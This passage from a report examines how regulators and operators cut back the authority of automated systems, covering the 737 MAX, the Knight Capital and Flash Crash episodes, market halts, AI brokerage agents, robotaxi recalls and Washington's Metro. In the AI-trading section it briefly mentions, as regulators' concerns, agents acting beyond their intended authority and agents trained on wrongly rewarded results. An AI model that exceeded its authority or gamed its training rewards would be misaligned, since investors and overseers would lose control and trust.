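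| Size | The same movement each time, with no limit on the total | Stops while the pilots can still control the nose by moving the column |
| Pilots' role | Safety depends on a quick reaction | Safety does not depend on how fast the crew carries out a procedure |

Under the last condition, it no longer matters whether pilots take four seconds or ten to react. The FAA required a design that would leave the crew enough control after any foreseeable stabiliser failure, even if they were slow to begin the procedure, rather than asking for better data on reaction times.

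During the new safety analysis, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely rare fault in the flight control computers that also required pilots to act quickly. Boeing made another fix, adding a monitor that detects and stops wrong stabiliser commands. The analysis revealed a danger that investigators of the two crashes had not been looking for, which is a good reason to repeat such an analysis whenever a system's authority grows.

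The other two fixes covered sensor maintenance and a warning that appears when the sensors disagree. Boeing had meant every MAX to have this warning, but a software error left it working on fewer than 20% of them. Pilots also had to complete a session in a full flight simulator before flying the revised aircraft. Avoiding simulator training had been one of Boeing's main goals for the MAX.

The FAA's review took more than 22 months, so it began about two months before the second crash. More than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked on it full time, and the FAA puts the total at over 60,000 hours. That includes only about 50 hours of the agency's own flight and simulator tests, though its staff also analysed more than 4,000 hours of testing by Boeing. This time the FAA kept every MCAS-related approval for itself.

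The FAA also asked for a second opinion from specialists who had not worked on the original certification. Some came from other government agencies, though at least one was a senior FAA adviser. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) lists 11 items that the group wanted resolved before the aircraft returned, and the group closed all of them. Four of its eight longer-term recommendations were still open when the MAX was cleared to fly, including one to make it clearer to pilots which warning to deal with first.

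### After the return

The grounding lasted 20 months (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). A month after the grounding ended, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who do certification work and made it illegal to put undue pressure on them.

Boeing itself has since regained some authority. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, the FAA again allowed the company to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). These certificates confirm only that each finished aircraft matches the already approved design.

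Changes to the MAX continue. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA approved the largest version, which has an improved angle-of-attack system, in October 2026. Airlines have until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, to add further protection against false sensor readings to the MAX aircraft they already fly. They must also give pilots a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, which would remove some of the distractions the two crews faced.

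## What stops a trading algorithm, and what can go wrong with the stop?

The FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash. A trading program can nearly ruin its owner in under an hour, so stock markets use limits and halts that work within seconds or minutes. A brokerage firm can block its own orders before they reach an exchange. An exchange can pause trading in one company's stock, and all the exchanges can halt trading together.

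In 2012 the US firm Knight Capital had no adequate block of this kind and lost over $460 million from one morning's trading. In 2016 China withdrew a new rule that halted trading across the market, after only four trading days, because its regulator thought the rule was doing more harm than good.

### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A Knight router called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without anyone approving each one. The main account of the router's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

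In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. The failure developed as follows:

1. Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. It would now switch on the new function.
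2. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
3. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg.
4. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg, which now kept sending orders.

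SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short, without owning them.

Knight had several chances to catch the fault. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

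After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to SMARS. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate and all went into that account, they passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic stop set that low might have interrupted ordinary business. But even a limit of $100 million would have stopped SMARS in about 41 seconds, long before anyone could have found the missed server.

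### A repair that spread the fault

Knight's technicians tried to find the problem while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural response when trouble starts just after an update. This made things worse because, without the new code, the flag switched on Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC's order does not give the time of the removal, so it is unclear how much of the loss resulted from it.

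Programmers call a return to older code a rollback, but this one did not reduce SMARS's authority, because the router could still send as many orders as before. The technicians could have stopped the orders by disconnecting it from the market, without first understanding the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

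Disconnecting would have delayed customers' orders, a real harm for a broker but a small one compared with what happened. It also would not have removed the positions Knight already held. After the orders stopped, the firm still had to get out of about $6.65 billion of unwanted trades at whatever prices it could get. A trading program's fallback state therefore has to include a plan for its open positions.

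Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, costing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited that system to market hours and made it stop quoting after a trade. These restrictions were reasonable, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because one of its trading groups already had them for some strategies.

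### Limits before an order leaves the firm

A rule against this kind of failure already existed. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. They must have controls designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that are wrong in price or size, either singly or over a short period;
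- orders that look like duplicates.

As the SEC described the rule in 2013, it required each broker to choose suitable limits rather than setting one dollar limit for every firm. Each broker also had to review its controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. Letting brokers choose their limits makes sense because an order that is routine for a large broker could bankrupt a small one, but a broker can also choose badly.

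Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Most of the controls applied before orders reached SMARS, when the 212 orders were still normal. The errors arose inside SMARS, so Knight needed a check on the orders it sent out.

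The SEC's order says that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. That is probably right, but a limit on outgoing orders would protect against many other faults as well, including ones nobody has thought of.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the fault cost the firm. Fear of the fine can have added little to Knight's reasons for avoiding such a loss. The case was probably more useful in showing other brokers which controls the SEC expected.

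### The crash of 6 May 2010

The rule followed a crash in which the damage came from many programs trading with one another. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it held against a fall. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index.

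The group's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, it would try to sell about 2,700 in the next. High volume normally suggests plenty of buyers, but the official report described fast trading firms passing contracts rapidly among themselves. If this doubled the volume to 60,000, the algorithm would try to sell 5,400, even though nobody wanted to hold more contracts.

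The fast firms had little room to absorb the sales. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the accounts they classed as intermediaries, which buy and sell throughout the day without building up large positions, never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, while the fund group was trying to sell more than twelve times as many. High-frequency traders' buying and selling was related to prices in the same way as on the three previous days. Their programs therefore contributed to the crash without any obvious malfunction. Testing each program in normal conditions would probably not have revealed the danger.

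This study was not fully independent of the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC and an early version of their paper informed the official report. Others have disputed parts of the story. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund group never placed orders designed to trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were of that type.

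By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders had fallen to under 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to do this when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the E-mini's price outside a permitted range of six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning.

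Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level. The fund group had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, less than half of its planned total, so the recovery did not depend on the group having finished selling.

The timing is good evidence that the pause helped by giving buyers a chance to return, but it isn't proof that prices would have kept falling without it. Most individual shares also recovered by 3:08, although they had no such pause.

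But between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders. The pause in futures trading had left related markets open, and some prices there kept falling.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Regulators responded within weeks. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the first version of their rule, approved that June, required every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes. This closed a gap, because a pause on one exchange does little if programs can keep trading the same share on another.

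The first version acted only after the price had moved, so a few absurd trades could happen before the pause. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing it with price bands, which block trades outside a moving range. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. The bands became permanent in 2019 and the market-wide thresholds in 2022, with these main terms:

| Control | Threshold | Effect |
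|---|---|---|
| Price band, larger shares above $3 | 5% above or below the average price over the last five minutes | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the market stays stuck at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Price band, most other shares above $3 | 10% | The same |
| First market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Second market-wide halt | 13% | Another 15 minutes |
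| Third market-wide halt | 20% | Trading ends for the day |

Cheaper shares have wider price bands, and many bands widen near the close. The 7% and 13% halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., while the 20% halt applies all day.

The lower market-wide thresholds would have triggered a halt in 2010, when the S&P 500 fell by more than 8% at its worst. The old rules required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which fell slightly less than that.

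Market-wide halts would not have helped against a failure like Knight's, though. Its unwanted purchases and sales, spread over 154 stocks, nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of about $350 million. Such trading could move individual prices a lot without moving the index much. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading while the price moved by over 10%. Price bands limit these price moves, which protects the market, but the firm can keep losing money while prices stay inside the band.

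### More than a thousand pauses in one day

The bands had their hardest early test on 24 August 2015. After share prices fell sharply in China, US investors rushed to sell at the opening. The S&P 500 dropped by about 5% within minutes, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. But SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, an average of almost three each.

Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. Normally a fund's price stays close to the value of its holdings, because when the price falls below that value, trading firms buy the fund and sell the shares it holds. That morning many shares opened late or paused, so the firms could not be sure what the funds were worth. They also risked buying a fund just before it paused and being unable to sell it. Many firms held back, and some funds fell by over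 30% while the shares in them fell far less.

The bands could then slow the recovery. If a fund reopened at a price that was much too low, the exchange set the new band around that price. Buyers pushing the price back towards the fund's proper value could hit the top of the band and cause another pause.

The market might not have done better without the pauses, since they blocked some trades at even worse prices and the panic began before them. But hundreds of separate pauses made it harder for traders to compare prices, which they needed to do to correct the errors. The exchanges later changed their reopening auctions so that a pause can continue if buyers and sellers still can't agree on a reasonable price.

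### China's four-day halt

China introduced its market-wide halt on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day. Both halts took effect on the first day and again on 7 January, when investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

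The regulator blamed what economists call the magnet effect, in which investors sell faster as a halt gets closer, making it more likely. Suppose the index is down 4.5% and an investor needs cash by tomorrow. If there were no halt, she might wait an hour to see whether prices recover. But if trading stops at 5%, waiting could leave her unable to sell, so she sells now. If many investors do the same, their selling triggers the halt.

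China's thresholds made the problem worse. Once trading resumed after the 5% halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day. On 7 January that further fall took only a minute or two. This burst of selling is the best evidence for the magnet effect, but it is not conclusive, because investors were also worried about weak manufacturing, a falling currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Shares also fell a good deal further that month after the halt was removed.

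The US experience in March 2020 was better. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index never reached the second threshold of 13%, though it closed down about 12% on 16 March. The two thresholds are six percentage points apart in the US, compared with two in China, so American investors had less reason to fear an immediate second halt. The markets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the wider gap, but the US case shows that one market-wide halt need not lead straight to another.

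An investor who sells early is responding sensibly to a threshold she can see. A trading program could learn to do the same, and faster. Hiding the threshold would reduce early selling but leave honest traders unable to plan for a halt.

### AI agents with brokerage accounts

Small investors can now let AI agents trade for them. In May 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own agents. An agent can trade only with the money its owner puts into a separate account. It does not need approval for each trade, but the owner gets a notification afterwards and can disconnect the agent at any time. The Information reports that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July.

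The separate account caps the total amount of the owner's money the agent can reach, even while the owner is asleep. Knight had no cap on the total. The disconnect button is weaker protection because someone has to notice the problem and press it. Stopping new trades also leaves existing positions in place, as it did at Knight.

Agents trading in separate accounts can still fail together. If many customers use the same few AI models, their agents might all react to false news by selling the same share. This could have a large effect on a small company's share price, but for now the effect on the whole market would probably be limited. To match the $4.1 billion sale of 2010, each of 70,000 accounts would have to sell more than $58,000 of shares at about the same time.

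US regulators have so far mostly offered advice and asked questions about AI agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, discussed them in its annual oversight report in December 2025. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that brokers consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to track and restrict agents' actions. FINRA also warned that an agent could harm investors or markets if its developers rewarded the wrong results in training.

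In January 2026 FINRA followed with a longer discussion of agents. It listed the risk that they would act beyond their intended authority, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* covers "trade execution agents", which analyse the market, develop strategies and carry out trades with varying amounts of human oversight. FINRA advises brokers to build strong supervision early, before agents take on more complex work.

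In June 2026, two House Democrats led a letter asking the SEC for its views on agents that trade for small investors (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked what protections existed, whether the agency had evaluated the risks to the market, and how legal responsibility was divided between brokers and AI developers (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).

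The CFTC scheduled a panel for 28 October to discuss whether and how its existing rules apply when agents trade for someone else, as EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports. The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach that takes account of the risks, and he asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

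The older controls still offer some protection. An exchange's price bands apply to an order whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent placed it, and the market access rule covers brokers that give customers access to an exchange. But an agent with accounts at several brokers could split its trades among them. Each broker would see only its own share, so a limit at one broker would cap only part of the agent's trading.

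## Why have driverless cars lost permission or been recalled?

Driverless car companies get permission to operate one by one, so a regulator can stop one and leave the others on the road, whereas a market-wide halt stops every trader at once. California stopped Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise never again carried the public in cars without a driver. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, issued five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. It stayed in business throughout, but twice stopped carrying passengers on freeways.

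In the United States, a recall is a formal notice in which a manufacturer tells the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, about a safety defect and its remedy. Cars can stay on the road during a recall, and a company can install new software before it files the notice. This kind of recall fixes the car without reducing its authority to drive itself.

### Driver assistance and driverless service

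Driver assistance steers and brakes, but the driver is on the loop, meaning they must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) both work this way.

Staff can advise a driverless car remotely or drive out to it, but the software must handle any emergency that lasts only a few seconds. If a driver-assistance system proves unsafe, its maker can try to make drivers pay more attention. A driverless company doesn't have that option, so it has to change the software or limit where and when the car drives.

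### California's permit steps

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. It adopted new rules in April 2026, and Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, describes three steps:

1. The company tests its cars with a safety driver.
2. It tests them without one.
3. It applies to deploy them, which means offering them for public use.

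Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. After the DMV widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, Waymo still needed the Commission's approval to serve San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

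Fifty thousand miles is about four years of driving for a typical American, and many bad drivers go that long without a serious crash. This requirement can therefore reveal only frequent faults, so the safety case has to provide most of the evidence of safety. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, but only six have permits to test without one.

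The 2026 rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Since July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026). These notices could give the DMV a record of near misses that does not depend on the company's reports.

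### Cruise's expansion and the crash

On 10 August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of emergency crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and the company agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

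This size cap left fewer chances for something to go wrong, but each remaining car was no safer because it ran the same software.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent reconstructed what the car did:

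1. The pedestrian landed in its lane about 0.8 seconds before it reached her. It began braking a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.
2. It came to a stop 1.8 seconds after the impact.
3. The software had classified the crash as a side impact. For a side impact it was programmed to pull over, not to stay where it was, so the car moved off again almost immediately.
4. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.
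5. Her body was holding back the car, and one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car for good, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The car stopped because of a suspected mechanical fault. The software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but never identified a person under the car.

### What the crash showed about the software

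Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But an attentive driver would have known that the car had struck something and would have checked before driving on.

Two errors led to the dragging. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly located her at the side of the car. The map also mislabelled the edge of the road, so the software moved the car to find a better place to stop, even though it was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop.

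Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another collision, but it is dangerous after hitting a pedestrian unless the software has located the person. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after such a crash.

Remote staff offered little protection. They had less than two seconds before the car started moving again, and Fortune (2024) reports that even the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

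Cruise said its cars had driven more than five million miles before this first injury to a pedestrian. That record gave some evidence about how often the cars hit people, but almost none about what they would do after hitting someone, because that had hardly ever happened.

### What the disclosure showed about the company

An employee reported the dragging in a company-wide message at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed regulators and city officials that day. In most of these briefings, Cruise staff played or tried to play a 45-second video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly.

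Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They gave journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and did not correct the story after they had the full recording.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

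Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators and could not determine conclusively which video the DMV had seen. Its conclusion also looks generous because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report with NHTSA that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

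New software could fix how the car pulled over after the crash. Cruise's failure to disclose fully what had happened was harder to remedy, because the DMV relied on Cruise for much of what it knew about the cars, including whether any repair had worked. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a direct result of how Cruise had handled its regulators, and the cars had kept running for three weeks after the crash. The DMV might still have suspended Cruise over the crash alone.

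Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it went back to the first permit step, restarting in Phoenix with people driving and then with safety drivers supervising the software, and later did the same in other cities. In December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market.

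### Tesla's added warnings

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars, nearly all it had sold there, because of Autopilot. NHTSA had been investigating since 2021, after a series of Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. It concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive and to stop them from using it on unsuitable roads. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out new software. The update added more checks on the driver and more prominent warnings, and it could suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

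Autopilot kept its ability to steer, brake and accelerate. Only the lockout reduced its authority, and only for individual drivers.

NHTSA closed the first investigation in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part. On the same day it opened a second investigation to determine whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had also crashed. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily switch that part off, so it was weakest for the drivers who most needed it.

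Even a good warning system will not prevent every crash, so crashes after an update do not prove that it failed. NHTSA would need to know whether crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on had fallen, which is hard to measure because it has no full count of those miles.

NHTSA opened two more inquiries into Full Self-Driving, one in October 2024 over crashes in poor visibility and one in October 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights. But in July 2026 it closed a four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That month federal investigators also said that the driver of a Tesla that killed a woman in her home had pressed the accelerator to full speed, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving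 feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). These investigations do not establish whether the 2023 warnings worked.

Tesla also began commercial driverless service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). If the Cybercab's software proves unsafe, Tesla cannot fall back on warning the driver.

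### Waymo's recalls

The recalls that Waymo filed from December 2025 differed in what they did to its cars' authority:

| Recall | Fault | Remedy when filed | Authority lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software, already installed | None |
| May 2026 | Drove into standing water on faster roads | In development | Driving in some bad weather |
| June 2026 | Entered closed construction zones on freeways | In development | Freeway driving |
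| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Cars kept off freeways | Freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | In development | None reported |

The school bus fault began in August 2025, when a software update changed the effect of older code, as had happened with Knight Capital's router. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children might be crossing.

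Waymo installed a software fix for illegal school bus passing in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it considered the fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo was probably too confident. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining two further incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the correction had worked. NHTSA said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update, as Reuters reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). However, Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since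 March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

The freeway fault also returned after a correction. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars entered construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo stopped freeway service in May and began restoring it on 29 July.

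*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, again without a collision. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, 15 weeks after freeway rides had resumed, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Waymo then halted freeway rides in its other markets.

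Waymo said in its June recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, that its cars had sometimes given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In this case, as in the school bus fault and Cruise's pull-over, a sensible rule (avoid hazards, don't block a bus, get out of traffic) overrode a more important one. Testing each rule separately would not reveal this kind of fault.

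### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In December 2025 it also claimed one-twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, roughly 25 times as far as Cruise's cars had when Cruise lost its permits.

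This is much better evidence than Cruise ever had. Waymo compiles the comparisons itself, but outsiders can check part of them because Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA. The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo compares its cars with. It is harder to say whether Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show a lower rate of deaths, which are far rarer than injuries.

Driverless cars can have a good average safety record and still have a serious fault. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles, and driverless cars have 0.05, which is 95% fewer. Now suppose the driverless cars spend one mile in a thousand in closed construction lanes, where they have ten serious crashes per million miles. Their average rises only to 0.06, still 94% fewer than human drivers. Road workers would be in great danger, though passengers would hardly notice the difference.

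The recalls therefore do not disprove Waymo's claim, but the faults behind them still matter even if the claim is true. Crash rates are useful for deciding whether the service should exist at all, while fault reports are useful for deciding where and when it should run.

### Why some faults cost more authority than others

The amount of harm does little to explain why driverless cars lose permission or are recalled. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, but Waymo kept its permissions. It lost its freeway service over the construction-zone incidents, although they hurt nobody.

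Whether a company faces a recall or loses its permit depends partly on the regulator's powers. NHTSA can press a company to recall defective cars, but it does not license robotaxi services. California's DMV licenses them, so it can withdraw or narrow a permit. In Texas, local authorities asked Waymo to stop operating near schools, and it refused.

It also matters whether a fault can be separated from the rest of the service. Waymo can take its cars off freeways and still serve most of a city. But police may direct traffic by hand on any street, so the only sure protection against a fault in how the cars respond to them would be to stop every car. A regulator might reasonably tolerate a moderate risk for a few weeks to avoid stopping the whole service. By the same reasoning, though, a company could lose less authority over a widespread fault than over an equally dangerous local one.

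School buses fall in between, because they run at known hours on school days. Waymo could have kept its cars off school bus routes at those times until it had evidence from a full term that the correction worked. It would have lost some rides, but the restriction would have protected children if the correction failed.

A fault that comes back after a repair is a stronger reason to cut authority than the same fault appearing for the first time, because it also casts doubt on the company's testing. In its freeway ban, the DMV stressed that similar incidents in May had already led to "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Regulators have not applied this principle evenly. The school bus incidents also continued after a repair, but so far they have led only to an inquiry.

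The freeway ban has risks of its own. Some passengers will take longer trips on city streets, which have more crashes per mile than freeways. Others will switch to human drivers, who have 20 times as many serious crashes per mile if Waymo's figure of a 95% reduction is right. That figure comes mostly from city streets, however, so it is weak evidence about freeways. The ban does protect road workers, who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

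California's freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). This condition is much vaguer than the FAA's list for the 737 MAX because it doesn't specify a required test, mileage or period without incidents. Waymo may continue to test on freeways with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). This puts the company back at the first permit step for freeways, but it can still collect evidence there.

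## How did Washington's Metro return to automatic trains?

Washington's subway, the Metro, took about fifteen years to restore automatic driving after a collision killed nine people in June 2009, whereas Waymo's first absence from freeways lasted less than three months. Investigators blamed the equipment that detects trains, not the software that drives them, but human drivers took over anyway. Automatic driving returned to one line in December 2024 and to all six by June 2025. Trains now overshoot station platforms far more often than they did under human drivers, though the operator reports that none has passed a red signal in automatic mode.

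The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) operates the Metro. For each line, it needed the consent of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent body that oversees the system's safety.

### Driving trains and detecting them

Automatic train operation controls a train's speed and stops it at each platform, using signals from coils in the track bed to find the stopping point. A person stays in the cab to make announcements, watch the track and work the doors, according to The GW Hatchet. That person is on the loop because they can also stop the train.

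A separate system, automatic train protection, detects trains and keeps them apart. It uses track circuits, which run a current through the rails of each section of track. When a train enters a section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the system detects the train from the change in current.

On 22 June 2009, a faulty track circuit near Fort Totten station, on the Red Line, failed to detect a stopped train. A second train, running in automatic mode, hit it. The crash killed the second train's operator and eight passengers, and injured about 80 other people, according to WTOP's *Red Line to return to automatic train operation after deadly 2009* (2015). The NTSB blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling, according to ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026).

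WMATA then put every train under manual control. This made sense at first, although it did not repair the circuits and it took authority away from software that had not failed. Automatic driving is only as safe as the detection it relies on, and a driver may see a stopped train that the circuits have missed. The driver is a weak check in a tunnel or on a curve, but does not depend on the circuits. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such independent check.

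### Why manual running lasted so long

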